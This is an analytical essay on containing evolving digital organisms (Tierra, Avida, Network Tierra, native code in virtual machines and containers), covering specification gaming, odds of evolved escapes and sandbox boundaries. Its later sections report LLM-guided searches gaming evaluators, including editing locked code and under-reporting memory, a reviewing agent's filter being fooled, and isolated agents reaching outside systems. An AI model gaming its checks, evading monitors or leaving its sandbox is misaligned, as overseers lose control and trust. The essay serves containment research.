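Evolution has often exploited faults that experienced researchers had missed. But natural selection favors a change only if it already helps its carrier reproduce, and most steps toward an escape would not.

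### Faults that evolution has exploited

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes from researchers whose evolving programs had surprised them. They picked these from 90 submissions, so the collection is good evidence of what evolution can do but not of how often it does it.

In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was a neural network that had evolved under selection for winning. It could choose extremely distant squares, and opening with such a move won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match. The network did not copy itself anywhere. It crashed the other programs through the ordinary channel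 for moves, much as a creature might crash an analysis program that reads its genome.

Several anecdotes concern simulated physics. Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures built from blocks and rewarded them for swimming fast. His simulator calculated motion in small time steps, and its errors grew when something moved quickly, so creatures evolved to twitch small body parts and get free energy from the errors. When Sims rewarded jumping, creatures evolved to knock two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air.

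Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck and rewarded low stress on the plane and pilot. Almost at once, some programs scored near-perfectly by braking so violently that the number for the force grew too large to store and rolled over to zero. An interpreter could easily have a similar fault. In Feldt's and Sims's experiments, though, the faults only produced wrong numbers inside the simulation.

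An exploit of this kind also works only where the fault exists. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, retells an experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber used an evolutionary algorithm to train a player for the video game Doom. The player practiced inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The algorithm rewarded high scores and found ways of moving that kept the imitation's monsters from shooting, but these fail in the real game. Similarly, a creature that exploited a fault in Tierra would gain nothing from it on a computer without Tierra.

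The anecdote most relevant to a laboratory's safety checks comes from Avida. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his organisms from evolving faster replication, which is normally an advantage in Avida. After each mutation, he had the system measure the mutant in a separate test environment and kill it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then rose. Ofria found that the test always supplied the same input numbers, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.

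Ofria then varied the inputs. Organisms evolved that performed the tasks that sped them up only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking each lineage and killing any organism that outpaced its ancestors. The organisms never left Avida and used only the instructions they were allowed. But a laboratory that tests its organisms for dangerous behavior and deletes those that fail is selecting for organisms that pass the test, which may not be harmless.

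In one case an evolved program did change something outside itself. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, rewarded programs whose output came close to a target stored in text files. One variant deleted those files, and the scoring code, left with no target to compare against, gave perfect marks to that variant and all its peers. The variant could delete the files because it ran as an ordinary program with permission to do so. It did not copy itself, and since its peers got the same marks, selection did not favor it over them.

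### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which a computer evolved circuits on a physical board of transistors joined by programmable switches, and measured how each circuit behaved. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythm, running at 25,000 cycles a second without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. Early runs that rewarded only oscillation failed, so Layzell rewarded any strong output, even noise, along with an accurate and constant frequency.

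Ten of 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory. The signals were stable enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

Bird and Layzell describe incoming radio signals but report no circuit that sent anything out, and the scoring would not have rewarded one that did. Other circuits depended on their surroundings in odder ways. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, and some stopped working when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

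This is a good reason to be wary of evolving anything directly on hardware, where a designer cannot list every physical effect that might matter. But Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because the experimenter decides beforehand how a simulated agent can interact with its environment. In Tierra, a radio wave could affect a creature only by changing a number in the soup or in a virtual processor. This supports Ray's choice of a simulator, although faults in the interpreter allow interactions that the experimenter did not choose.

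### The odds of a blind search

Suppose that exploiting a fault takes one exact sequence of instructions, and that an incomplete sequence gives a creature no advantage. Selection then cannot guide creatures toward the full sequence, so they can find it only by chance. The following figures are illustrative.

With 32 equally likely instructions, a random sequence of four has about a 1 in a million chance (1 in 32<sup>4</sup>) of being the right one. For a sequence of eight, the chance is about 1 in 1.1 trillion (1 in 32<sup>8</sup>). If a soup produced ten million fresh random sequences a day, the average wait would be about 2.5 hours for four instructions, 300 years for eight and 300 million years for twelve.

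An average wait of 300 years still leaves a chance of about 1 in 300 in any given year. The average depends heavily on the assumptions. The average wait in days is 32<sup>*n*</sup> / (*k* × *r*), where *n* is the length of the sequence, *k* is the number of different sequences that would work, and *r* is the number of trials a day. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time for a sequence of length eight.

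| Assumption | Average wait |
|---|---|
| One exact sequence, ten million trials a day | 300 years |
| A thousand times as many trials | 110 days |
| A thousand sequences that work equally well | 110 days |
| The first four instructions are harmless, and 1 percent of creatures already carry them | 10 days |
| The first four instructions help a creature reproduce | 5 hours, plus the time they take to spread |
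| Each correct instruction helps as it is added | 2 seconds, plus the time for each to spread |

Rewarded steps make the most difference because they let the soup find the two halves one at a time. It finds the first half in about a million attempts, keeps it, and finds the second in about a million more. Without rewarded steps, it has to get both halves right in the same trial, which takes a million times a million attempts.

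Larger populations help only a little, because each instruction added to the sequence multiplies the number of possible sequences by 32. Running a thousand times as many trials therefore compensates for only about two more instructions (32 × 32 = 1,024).

Most newborn creatures in a real soup are copies of a parent with at most one or two changes, not fresh random sequences. Evolution therefore searches thoroughly near genomes that already work and hardly at all elsewhere, so the calculation fits best when no working genome is close to the required sequence.

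### Evidence on what shortens the search

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested the effect of rewarded steps in Avida. They wanted organisms to evolve a function called EQU, which compares two 32-bit numbers and reports the positions where they match. The shortest program they could write for it has 19 instructions. *Discover* magazine puts the chance of random mutations alone producing it at about one in a thousand trillion trillion.

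In the main experiment, organisms that performed EQU ran 32 times faster, and those that performed any of eight simpler functions got smaller speed increases. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, so the simpler steps toward it earned nothing. None of these populations evolved EQU, even though they produced more genomes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million).

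This is the best evidence that an escape is unlikely to evolve if it brings no benefit until it is complete. The same study shows that it is hard to block evolution by removing a particular step. When Lenski and colleagues withdrew the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU, including at least one under each of the 36 reward schemes. If a laboratory fixed one useful fault in its interpreter, creatures might still reach the same result through other faults.

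The steps don't all have to be helpful, either. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a mutation that was harmful when it appeared. One such mutation cut the organism's fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever carried it, but another mutation in one of their offspring produced EQU, and the descendants took over the population. Selection makes such a path less likely but doesn't rule it out, and a larger population contains more carriers of harmful mutations at any time.

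Variety within a population also seems to help. Ofria later repeated the experiment with a limited supply of the numbers that organisms process, which let several types coexist. According to Discover, every population then evolved EQU, in about a fifth of the time.

The number of equivalent sequences can also be large. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) tested all of the roughly 209 billion possible Avida programs with eight instructions and found that 914 could replicate, while none with seven could. At ten million trials a day, finding one particular program out of 209 billion would take 57 years on average, but finding any of the 914 would take 23 days. Almost three-quarters of the replicators belong to four large clusters in which single mutations lead from one replicator to another, so a lineage can change its code considerably without losing the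 ability to copy itself.

For longer programs, assuming that only one sequence can replicate is even more misleading. *From Entropy to Information* (2015) considers the hand-written Avida replicator of 15 instructions. If it were the only replicator of that length, a thousand processors, each testing a million sequences a second, would need about 50,000 years to find it. But a sample of a billion random sequences, which the same processors could test in one second, contained 58 replicators, all different.

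How common replicators are may not be a good guide to how common exploits are, and nobody appears to have counted the genomes that would exploit a given fault in an interpreter. Genomes that give a creature control of the host are presumably much rarer than those that only crash it.

### Which steps toward an escape would pay

Some faults could benefit a creature well before it reached another computer. If a stray write to the interpreter's records moved a creature away from the top of the reaper's queue, or gave it extra processor time, the creature would leave more offspring. Selection would then favor the stray write, just as it favored twitching in Sims's swimmers. In a later experiment, native-code creatures did get around a guard program. Evolution would probably find such a fault during a long run if one were easy to reach, and the researcher might see the result as a clever adaptation.

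Software agents quickly learn to cross a boundary when crossing it is rewarded immediately. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that controlled small armies in the game StarCraft II and earned rewards for winning. The agents learned by trial and error, not by evolution. They learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's own, fairly competent computer player then took over and won the battle. The agents stayed inside the game but left the area the researchers meant to confine them to, because a single simple behavior was enough to get them out and earned the full reward.

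The later steps of an escape would benefit a mutant much less. A fault that crashes the interpreter stops the mutant along with all its rivals, so selection can't build on it. Running native code might help a creature if the code copied it faster within the soup, but a creature that makes the processor jump to the wrong place will nearly always cause a crash. No obvious series of small improvements leads from a harmless stray write to a working native program.

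Code for reaching another computer would give a creature no advantage until a copy ran there. Opening a connection and sending half a genome only takes time that a competitor could use to reproduce. If the code required 20 exact bytes of native code, the chance of a random match would be about 1 in 10<sup>48</sup>. Even if a trillion trillion different sequences worked, it would be about 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>. The odds improve if the host already contains code for sending creatures, as Network Tierra's interpreter did, because a creature would only have to trigger it. But a creature sent that way would still need a copy of Tierra on the receiving computer.

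Blind evolution is therefore very unlikely to produce a creature that escapes through an interpreter fault. Lenski told Discover that Avida's organisms can live only in their own language, and that outside it "they'd drop dead". The evidence supports him, though creatures may well corrupt the host without escaping.

The selection argument applies only to the first escape, however. If a creature replicated on outside computers, selection would immediately favor any change that helped it spread slightly faster. The same is true of computer viruses, which already replicate there. Ofria expected harmful viruses to evolve on their own one day, and gave this as a reason for studying digital organisms first.

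### When a language model writes the variants

These odds all assume blind variation, in which a mutation is no more likely to produce a useful instruction than a useless one. This assumption fails when a language model, a program trained on large amounts of human writing and code, proposes the changes.

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, compared random mutation with a small model trained on changes that programmers had made to real code. They put up to five bugs into a short function that adds four bits and returns whether the sum is odd, then had each method try to repair it in one step. Random mutation became exponentially less successful with each added bug, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. The model could fix all five at once. It repaired four misnamed variables almost as easily as one, because it tended to correct them together.

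The blind-search calculation treats each instruction as a separate guess, so each one multiplies the expected number of attempts by 32. If a model had an even chance of getting each instruction right, again for illustration, it would need an average of 256 attempts at a sequence of eight, instead of 1.1 trillion. Kumar and colleagues, whose model wrote Core War programs, likewise say that a model's prior knowledge can speed up such searches by orders of magnitude.

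The argument about rewarded steps is also weaker for language models. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that asking a model for many independent solutions can often match an evolutionary search while generating much less text. A model that can write a complete program in one attempt doesn't need the incomplete versions to be useful. Its training data also includes a lot of code that opens network connections and starts programs on other machines, so this may be the easiest step for it, even though random mutation seems very unlikely to produce it.

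Searches guided by language models have already exploited faults in the software that evaluates their results. In *Vulcan* (2025), a model wrote rules for which data to keep in a cache, and the search rewarded good performance. After fifty rounds the rules seemed to beat a simple baseline by 3 to 5.1 percent, but part of the gain came from under-reporting how much memory they used. Programs with memory-safety bugs also passed the evaluation, and such bugs include the stray writes that threaten an interpreter.

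*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for ways to discard part of a language model's working memory. One program discarded nothing and scored well because the evaluator never checked how much it had kept. A later program used the same trick by altering code that was supposed to be locked. The default prompt had not told the model about the markers that identified the locked code. Both programs gained only a higher score and did not escape the computer, but the second case shows that locking code only by convention does not prevent changes to it.

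Selection can then spread what the model has written. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent so often that its trick spreads through the population. In the paper's system, a second AI agent inspects each candidate and bars suspicious ones from breeding. This should catch the obvious cases, but Ofria's experience suggests that over many generations such a filter would also favor tricks the inspecting agent doesn't recognize.

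AI systems themselves can also act on other computers. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents reached outside systems, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by staff of the research organizations METR and Redwood Research.

A model asked to write better creatures will usually write creatures without exploits. Whether it writes an exploit depends on what it learned in training, the prompt and what the experiment rewards, so nobody can calculate the probability from the exploit's length. The laboratory should plan as if a competent programmer were writing the mutations. Leaving the interpreter's source code out of the prompt may help if the virtual machine is new, but Tierra's source code may well be in a model's training data, since Ray made it public in the 1990s.

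## Linking virtual worlds across the internet: the Network Tierra experiment

Ray's next version of Tierra gave creatures instructions for sending themselves to other computers, the part of an escape that evolution is least likely to discover on its own. He did this because the creatures in the first version had stayed simple, which *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) attributed to their environment. On a single computer, a program of 20 to 60 bytes will outcompete a more elaborate one because it copies itself faster.

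The internet offered a larger and more varied habitat. Charrel's *Tierra Network Version Technical Report* puts its size in July 1994 at about 3.2 million computers. Ray wanted thousands of volunteers to run Tierra in the background, so that creatures could live on unused processor time. Since owners mostly sleep at night, creatures might do well to migrate around the planet and stay on its dark side. Ray hoped that such challenges would set off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the rapid diversification of animals more than 500 million years ago. According to Slack's *Virtual Evolution*, he estimated that the alternative, a single computer with enough complexity, would cost 300 million dollars.

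### How a creature travels

Creatures in Network Tierra cannot open a connection themselves. They ask the interpreter to do it:

1. The creature puts a number into one of its registers as a suggested address and executes an instruction to move, or to send its daughter away.
2. The interpreter compares the number with its list of participating computers and picks the closest match.
3. It packs up the genome and sends it to the copy of Tierra on that computer.
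4. The receiving copy places the genome in its own soup and runs it there.

The closest match is the address that differs from the suggestion in the fewest bits. Internet addresses then had 32 bits, but this example uses eight. Suppose a creature suggests 10100110 and the list contains 10110010, 01100111 and 00011100. These differ from the suggestion in two, three and five bits, so the creature goes to 10110010. The interpreter thus turns any number that a mutant produces into a permitted network address, as wrapping does for memory addresses.

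The list was less strict, because Tierra added any computer that sent it a message. This made joining easy, but Tierra at first sent its messages by UDP, an internet protocol that lets a sender give a false return address, so a prankster could probably have put a stranger's computer on the list. The stranger would have received unwanted messages, but no creature could have run on that computer without a copy of Tierra.

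Creatures also needed a way to choose a destination, so Ray's group gave them an instruction that sent a status request to another computer. The reply gave the speed at which Tierra was running there and the number of creatures sharing the processor. The network ancestor, a hand-written creature with 320 bytes of code, used some of its virtual processors to copy itself and others to compare these replies. It sent each daughter to the computer that offered the most processor time per creature.

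### Ray's comparison with email

In *Containment*, Ray compares Tierra to a mail program. Nobody controls the people who write emails, and some are malicious, but their messages "do not cause problems on the net because they are just data". Wild creatures would generate Tierra's messages, but the program that carried them would not evolve, and Ray considers it "as well behaved as the mail program".

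This example was unfortunate, because the Internet Worm of 1988 had broken into computers partly through a flaw in a mail program, and Melissa later spread as an email attachment. In both cases, software on the receiving computer carried out commands in a message.

Tierra also differs from a mail program in that it runs every genome that arrives, whereas a mail program keeps a message until somebody reads it. Ray's main argument still holds, because the interpreter, not the physical processor, runs the genomes. But a closer comparison would be a mail program that automatically opens every attachment inside a simulator, and few people would install one solely on the assurance that email is only data.

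The code that unpacks messages could also contain faults. Network Tierra originally sent four bytes for every one-byte instruction, which made the packaged ancestor 2,616 bytes long. Some routes accepted UDP messages of only about 1,500 bytes, so the ancestor could not travel between Japan and the United States. In 1996 Joseph Hart, a programmer in Ray's group, packed the instructions more tightly, split large messages into several packets and had Tierra reassemble them on arrival. Such code must handle missing, repeated and oversized pieces, and the creatures influence genome length. A mistake there could have let an arriving genome overwrite the interpreter's memory, although nobody seems to have found one.

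The comparison also leaves out volume. One unwanted email is harmless, but a million an hour can bring down a mail server. Ray anticipated this problem and promised hard limits on how much each creature could send, "to prevent mutants from spewing to the net". If the limits weren't enough, he proposed to charge creatures for network access.

### The security review

Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, a security expert famous for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review the project. Seven institutions offered a total of 130 computers for a test network, mainly to give Shimomura something to experiment on at the first Tierra workshop. He did not want to experiment on the network during the workshop, according to *A network experiment* (Ray, 1995).

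Shimomura does not appear to have published any findings. The best evidence of his views is Ray's summary of the workshop. Ray revised it after comments from eight participants, but Shimomura was not one of them.

At the workshop, Shimomura distinguished between what a system is meant to allow, what its designers think the program does, and what it actually does. He knew Tierra only in outline, but he raised two dangers that other network software didn't share.

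The first risk was that outsiders would hijack the network for something like code breaking, since a large Tierra network would be a general-purpose computer, perhaps the largest in the world. They could release a creature that both competed well and did their calculations. Ray doubted that this would work, because the extra calculations would slow the creature down and selection would remove it, much as bananas planted in a rain forest die. But everyone agreed that an attacker could succeed by setting up fake participants and flooding the network with such creatures.

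Manor Askenazi, another participant in the project, later tried to take over without flooding. *Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra* (Ray, 1996) describes his plan for very fast replicators to displace the wild creatures and then kill themselves, leaving the soups empty for creatures that did useful work. Askenazi found that the suicidal behavior evolved away before the takeover was complete. A self-destruct routine is therefore an unreliable way to contain creatures. A mutant that loses the routine leaves more offspring than its relatives, so selection works against the safeguard from the first generation.

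Shimomura's second concern was privacy. Because Tierra used only spare processor time, its speed showed how busy a computer was, and every participant could request that speed. The workshop decided that volunteers should know this before they joined. The leak got worse later when the group, to avoid annoying people, made Tierra sleep for 20 minutes whenever somebody touched the keyboard or mouse. The network recorded a sleeping computer's speed as zero, so anyone watching these figures could make a good guess about who was at their desk.

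The workshop's participants unanimously dismissed the fear that creatures would run wild on the internet, because the virtual machines confined them. In Shimomura's terms, they were judging the design. The group had not yet run a network creature with mutation switched on. When it did, in May 1996, the program crashed almost immediately.

### Why traffic grew

In the first tests, more than 90 percent of migrating creatures never arrived, even on a local network, mostly because messages came in faster than Tierra could process them. Creatures quickly evolved to stay where they were.

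The status requests were part of the cause. Their volume rose by two or three orders of magnitude early in evolution, and fell only as creatures stopped migrating. The increase was a side effect of damage to the genome. Before using stored information about another computer, the ancestor checked the information's age by halving it several times and rounding down. If the result was zero, the information was recent enough to use.

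If the ancestor halves the information's age five times, it accepts information up to 31 units old, because 31 becomes 15, 7, 3, 1 and then 0. A mutation that disables one halving lowers the limit to 15. A creature that has lost all five accepts only information of age zero, so it keeps requesting more.

Ray's group made each request use ten units of processor time instead of one, and killed any creature that sent a request while an earlier reply was still unread. Ray had promised hard limits, but these measures were penalties on creatures. Later the group had Tierra itself query every listed computer at regular intervals, so that creatures no longer needed to.

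To make creatures travel, the group periodically killed everything on one computer, a routine it called the apocalypse. A lineage survived only if some of its members lived elsewhere, so selection now favored the ability to spread between computers. The argument that selection does not reward the individual steps of an escape is weaker here, since sending a copy away could help a lineage immediately. However, creatures could only get better at using the route that Tierra gave them, which led only to other copies of Tierra.

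### The storms of 1997

From November 1996 to February 1997, the group tested the network on about 140 computers at seven institutions in Japan, the United States and Europe. Two people asked the group to remove Tierra from their machines, probably because they had noticed that their processors were constantly busy. Tierra ran at the lowest priority, so it should not have slowed down other programs. The sleep periods were partly a response to this. They made Tierra behave rather like a screen saver, a comparison Ray (1998) makes.

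On February 14, 1997, the group received a complaint that Tierra was causing packet storms, bursts of messages that congested the network. The group moved the experiment to the internal network of ATR, the Japanese research institute where Ray worked, to look for the cause.

One cause was a combination of faults, none of which would have done much harm alone. First, messages arrived in a burst, probably because mutants were sending too many requests. Once about 76 messages were waiting, the operating system stopped alerting Tierra to new ones, and Tierra never checked for them again. The computer could still send messages but not receive them.

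At the next apocalypse, Tierra killed all the creatures on that computer and filled the soup with random numbers. It left one virtual processor running so that the computer could still report a speed. Normally, immigrants would soon have replaced the random code, but none could get in. The processor kept executing random instructions, and on average one in 64 of them sent a status request.

The group had recorded a speed of 9,900 instructions a second on one computer. At that rate, random code would send about 155 requests a second. In the case the group traced in detail, messages stopped arriving 52.3 hours into a run, and the apocalypse came about 13 minutes later. Heavy traffic then continued on and off until the 76th hour, ending only because the computer had received no messages for a day and had dropped all the other computers from its list.

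The penalties for excessive requests could hardly have helped. A creature died if it sent a request while a reply was waiting, but no replies were getting through. Penalizing requests can also work by making wasteful creatures reproduce more slowly, but this random code wasn't reproducing. The code occasionally created new "cells", but Ray concluded that they did not contain their parents' code, because their numbers would otherwise have grown exponentially.

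The group then removed the request instruction. In the next test, it left the receiving fault in place to see what removing the instruction had achieved. Very few computers stopped receiving messages, and one that did stop sent very little.

Other bursts remained unexplained. In one, traffic from a computer rose about tenfold for three hours because far more creatures than usual were leaving it. Ray suspected mutants that did nothing but hop from one computer to the next, which would let them escape the reaper. To test this, the group wrote such a creature and released 400 copies on four computers. The copies disappeared within ten minutes, so such mutants were unlikely to be the cause.

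By May 1997, the group was again running Tierra internationally, this time on 156 computers. It had also begun comparing UDP with TCP, a protocol that slows down when the network is congested. Tierra ran about 50 percent faster with TCP on ATR's own network, but about four times faster with UDP internationally. Using TCP to limit congestion for other users would therefore have made the international runs much slower.

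In a full-scale test at the end of August, Tierra overloaded the slower connections and accounted for up to half of all traffic in and out of some better-connected sites. The group concluded that Tierra's normal level of activity was too high, so mutants and bugs were not the only problem. It planned to route all movement between sites through a server that would measure and limit the traffic. This plan was much closer to what Ray had promised in 1995.

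### Effects that leave without the creature

No creature is known to have run on a computer outside the Tierra network, so none escaped by the usual definition. But people uninvolved in the experiment still had to put up with its traffic.

In the spring of 1997, the group noticed that Tierra's speed temporarily doubled about every 65 minutes on eight of 29 computers. Another ATR researcher, Erik McDermott, was running calculations on the same machines at the same low priority. The two programs shared each processor about equally, so Tierra sped up whenever McDermott's program paused. Tierra must have slowed his calculations considerably.

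A virtual instruction set does not prevent effects like these, because the host system still carries out the creature's requests and can carry out too many of them. The worst documented traffic came from random numbers rather than an organism, because the host sent a message every time one particular number came up.

The remedy is a rate limit in the host that applies regardless of what the creatures do. If Tierra had discarded everything beyond ten requests a second, the computer with the random soup would have been a minor nuisance. A limit in the operating system or the network equipment would have been even better, because Tierra's own faults caused part of the trouble.

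Ray was also asking volunteers to accept these effects on trust. The license he included in the 1998 manual says the software's authors are not responsible for the consequences of using it, "no matter how awful, even if they arise from flaws in it".

### How the project ended

Network Tierra had a scientific success. In its first year of tests, creatures kept losing the code that compared computers, and simpler ones that migrated at random replaced them. Early in November 1997, Hart found a bug that had limited most creatures to information about the first 15 or so computers on the list. After he fixed this and a few other faults, the comparing code survived prolonged evolution for the first time.

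That run used 60 computers inside ATR, whose internal connections could handle the load, so the project's best result came from a network that was mostly free of the traffic problem. Blakeslee reported in *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment* that the creatures were roaming 150 computers around the world, but that figure probably describes the wider network.

The project did not achieve its second goal, a large increase in complexity. *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) described creatures that had evolved in the network from an ancestor with two reproductive and eight sensory cells. Ray and Hart were still presenting the project at a conference in Florida that July (*Tierra Tutorial*, 1999). The latest paper listed in the online bibliography *Joseph F. Hart* dates from 2000. The project seems to have ended gradually, without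 an announcement, and nothing suggests that an escape or a security incident ended it. The permanent reserve that Ray had proposed was never created.

### A replicator on today's internet

Hobbyists can now attempt something similar with much less effort. *unit* (Liedle, 2026) presents a self-replicating program whose first version took about eight days to develop. It runs directly on ordinary computers and finds other copies of itself over the internet. People had downloaded it about 225 times when Liedle first published it.

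Each organism, called a unit, includes its own interpreter for Forth, a simple programming language, whereas in Tierra one interpreter runs a whole population of creatures. A unit's genome is its dictionary of Forth commands, which can mutate. The interpreter does not mutate and is written in native machine code. When a unit replicates, it starts another copy of the entire program on the same computer and passes on its dictionary.

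Units also breed small Forth programs to solve arithmetic problems, such as finding the tenth Fibonacci number. Every 100 generations, the units send their best programs to units on strangers' computers, which add the good ones to their own populations. Mutations use only numbers, arithmetic, control flow and commands for rearranging data, so the evolved programs cannot open a connection or start a new unit.

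The full interpreter has 309 commands, though, including some for networking and replication, and units can send each other Forth code to run. Liedle does not say whether units restrict the commands they accept from others. If they don't, a malicious participant could make other people's units replicate or send messages. Units can require a shared password, but this is optional.

Liedle deducts energy for messages, as Ray proposed to do. A unit uses one point of energy to send a message and 200 to replicate, and it earns at least 50 by solving a problem. It also gains one point per tick of its internal clock for doing nothing, so even an idle unit can send a message every tick. A unit with no energy slows down but doesn't stop. Each unit keeps track of its own energy and the source code is public, so somebody could change the code to give a unit unlimited energy.

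For now, the program poses little risk of escape, because it spreads to a new computer only when somebody there installs it. The risk would be greater if a unit could install itself on other computers. Liedle names having genomes migrate between computers as an eventual goal, but if genomes could move only to computers already running a unit, the arrangement would be much like Network Tierra's.

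## Creatures in real machine code inside ordinary virtual machines

Tierra's creatures depend on its interpreter, but some experimenters have wanted creatures that run directly on a real processor. They can put such creatures in an ordinary virtual machine, a software-isolated computer that runs native machine code under a supervising program called a hypervisor. The physical computer is called the host, and everything inside the virtual machine, including its operating system, is called the guest.

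Unlike a Tierran genome, a native creature that gets out needs no interpreter, so it can run at once on any computer with the same processor family and operating system as the guest. If the guest runs Windows, that includes most of the world's PCs. A laboratory could reduce the number by choosing a rare operating system for the guest, because a native program must request memory and files from the operating system, and the form of these requests differs between systems.

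A creature may escape without exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor. Desktop virtualization programs usually connect a new virtual machine to the internet through the host, and many can share folders with it. The guest's disk is typically one large file on the host, so a student who copies that file to a laptop also copies every creature on it. The laboratory has to switch off the network connection and shared folders, and handle the disk files as carefully as stored organisms. It should also purge the host's drive afterwards.

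### Popek and Goldberg's conditions

In 1974 the computer scientists Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg set three conditions for a hypervisor:

- **Equivalence:** a program behaves as it would on the real machine, apart from differences in timing and in how much memory is available.
- **Efficiency:** the real processor executes all harmless instructions directly, without the hypervisor's help.
- **Resource control:** a program cannot use memory or other resources that the hypervisor has not given it, and the hypervisor can take resources back.

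Tierra fails the efficiency condition because its interpreter carries out every instruction itself. This is slow, but it lets the interpreter check each step. A hypervisor has to rely on the processor to stop the guest at the right moments.

Processors of the time had a supervisor mode, in which every instruction worked, and a more limited user mode for ordinary programs. In Popek and Goldberg's design, the hypervisor runs in supervisor mode and the guest in user mode. If the hypervisor gives a guest 10,000 memory cells starting at cell 50,000, the processor adds 50,000 to each address the guest uses, so the guest's cell 120 is actually cell 50,120. If the guest tries to use cell 10,000 or higher, the processor traps, meaning it stops the instruction and hands control to the hypervisor.

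The guest could get around the limit by changing the starting cell or the size, so the instruction that changes them must also trap. Popek and Goldberg called an instruction "sensitive" if it can change these limits or the processor's mode, or if its result depends on them. They called it "privileged" if it traps in user mode but not in supervisor mode. They proved that a hypervisor is possible if every sensitive instruction is privileged. The hypervisor can then intercept each one and imitate its effect within the guest's share of the machine.

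Popek and Goldberg proved only that obeying this rule is enough to make a processor virtualizable, though the Cooperative Computing Lab's *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades* presents it as a requirement. Hypervisors have run on processors that broke the rule, as PC processors did for decades. One PC instruction, POPF, can switch interrupts on or off in supervisor mode but silently skips that step in user mode, so the hypervisor isn't alerted and can't imitate it. Early PC hypervisors had to find such instructions and replace them before they ran. Intel and AMD added hardware support for virtualization in 2005 and 2006.

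A skipped instruction mostly makes the guest malfunction. A sensitive instruction that took effect without a trap would be worse for containment, because the guest could then change its own limits.

The theorem covers only the processor and memory. Popek and Goldberg left out of their model the disks, network adapters and other devices that real virtual machines have. They also assumed that the hypervisor contained no programming mistakes, but real hypervisors do.

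### Containers share the host's kernel

Many laboratories would find a container more convenient than a virtual machine, because it starts faster and uses less memory. A container is a group of ordinary programs that the operating system keeps apart from the rest by giving them their own view of files, running programs and the network. Every container on a computer shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices.

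A creature in a container sends its requests straight to the host's kernel. Linux accepts more than 300 kinds of request, and a serious flaw in how it handles one of them can let the creature escape. In a virtual machine, the same request goes to the guest's kernel. A creature that took over that kernel would still be inside the virtual machine and would need another flaw to reach the host.

In May 2026 AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had to prepare updates for its own version of Linux and for several services that run customers' containers, because of flaws in the Linux kernel. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* mainly reports that a researcher broke out of a virtual machine. It also says that virtual machines are seen as a stronger boundary than containers, which people trust less as many kernel flaws are discovered with AI.

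Virtual machines are still the better option for native creatures, but their advantage is less clear-cut than it sounds. KVM, the hypervisor most cloud providers use, is part of the Linux kernel, and the host's kernel also handles the guests' network traffic.

### How brittle native code is

Ray had expected native code to be too brittle for much evolution. In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) estimate that a mutation in the languages used for artificial life produces another working program in anywhere from several percent to tens of percent of cases. For x86, the instruction set most PCs use, they put the figure at a fraction of a percent.

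Suppose that 0.5 percent of mutations are harmless in native code and 20 percent are harmless in an artificial-life language. Out of 1,000 offspring with one mutation each, five would work in native code and 200 in the other language. If each offspring had three mutations, and each mutation independently had the same chance of being harmless, about one in 8 million would work in native code, compared with one in 125 in the other language. Evolution in native code would therefore be slow and depend almost entirely on single changes.

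Five working mutants are still enough to keep a lineage changing. Brittleness also doesn't contain offspring without mutations, which work as well as their parent. Random damage sometimes leaves a native program working. Iliopoulos and colleagues cite a variant of CIH, a Windows virus, that arose when corruption hit a part of the code the virus didn't need.

*Taking the redpill* (Sperl, 2010) estimated the share of harmless mutations differently, using programs that had evolved for several hundred generations. Mutations in the unused parts of a file do no harm, so their density there indicates how often mutations occur. If the density is lower in the working code, the missing mutations presumably killed the programs that carried them. By this measure, about 11.5 percent of mutations in ordinary x86 code were harmless, compared with 42 percent in a more tolerant form of code that Sperl had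 designed.

Neither figure is precise. The x86 figure is based on ten mutations. The 42 percent figure seems to contain an error, because the calculation uses a density of 0.092 for the unused parts, while Sperl's counts give 0.062. Using 0.062 would give about 62 percent. Sperl also counted only mutations that had become fairly common in the population, and some harmless ones may have spread by luck, so it isn't surprising that the x86 figure is so far above a fraction of a percent. By both estimates, ordinary native code is the more fragile kind. But Sperl also showed that a determined programmer can make programs on a real PC much less fragile, so a laboratory can't rely on fragility if its creatures were designed to evolve.

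### Evolving programs on a real PC

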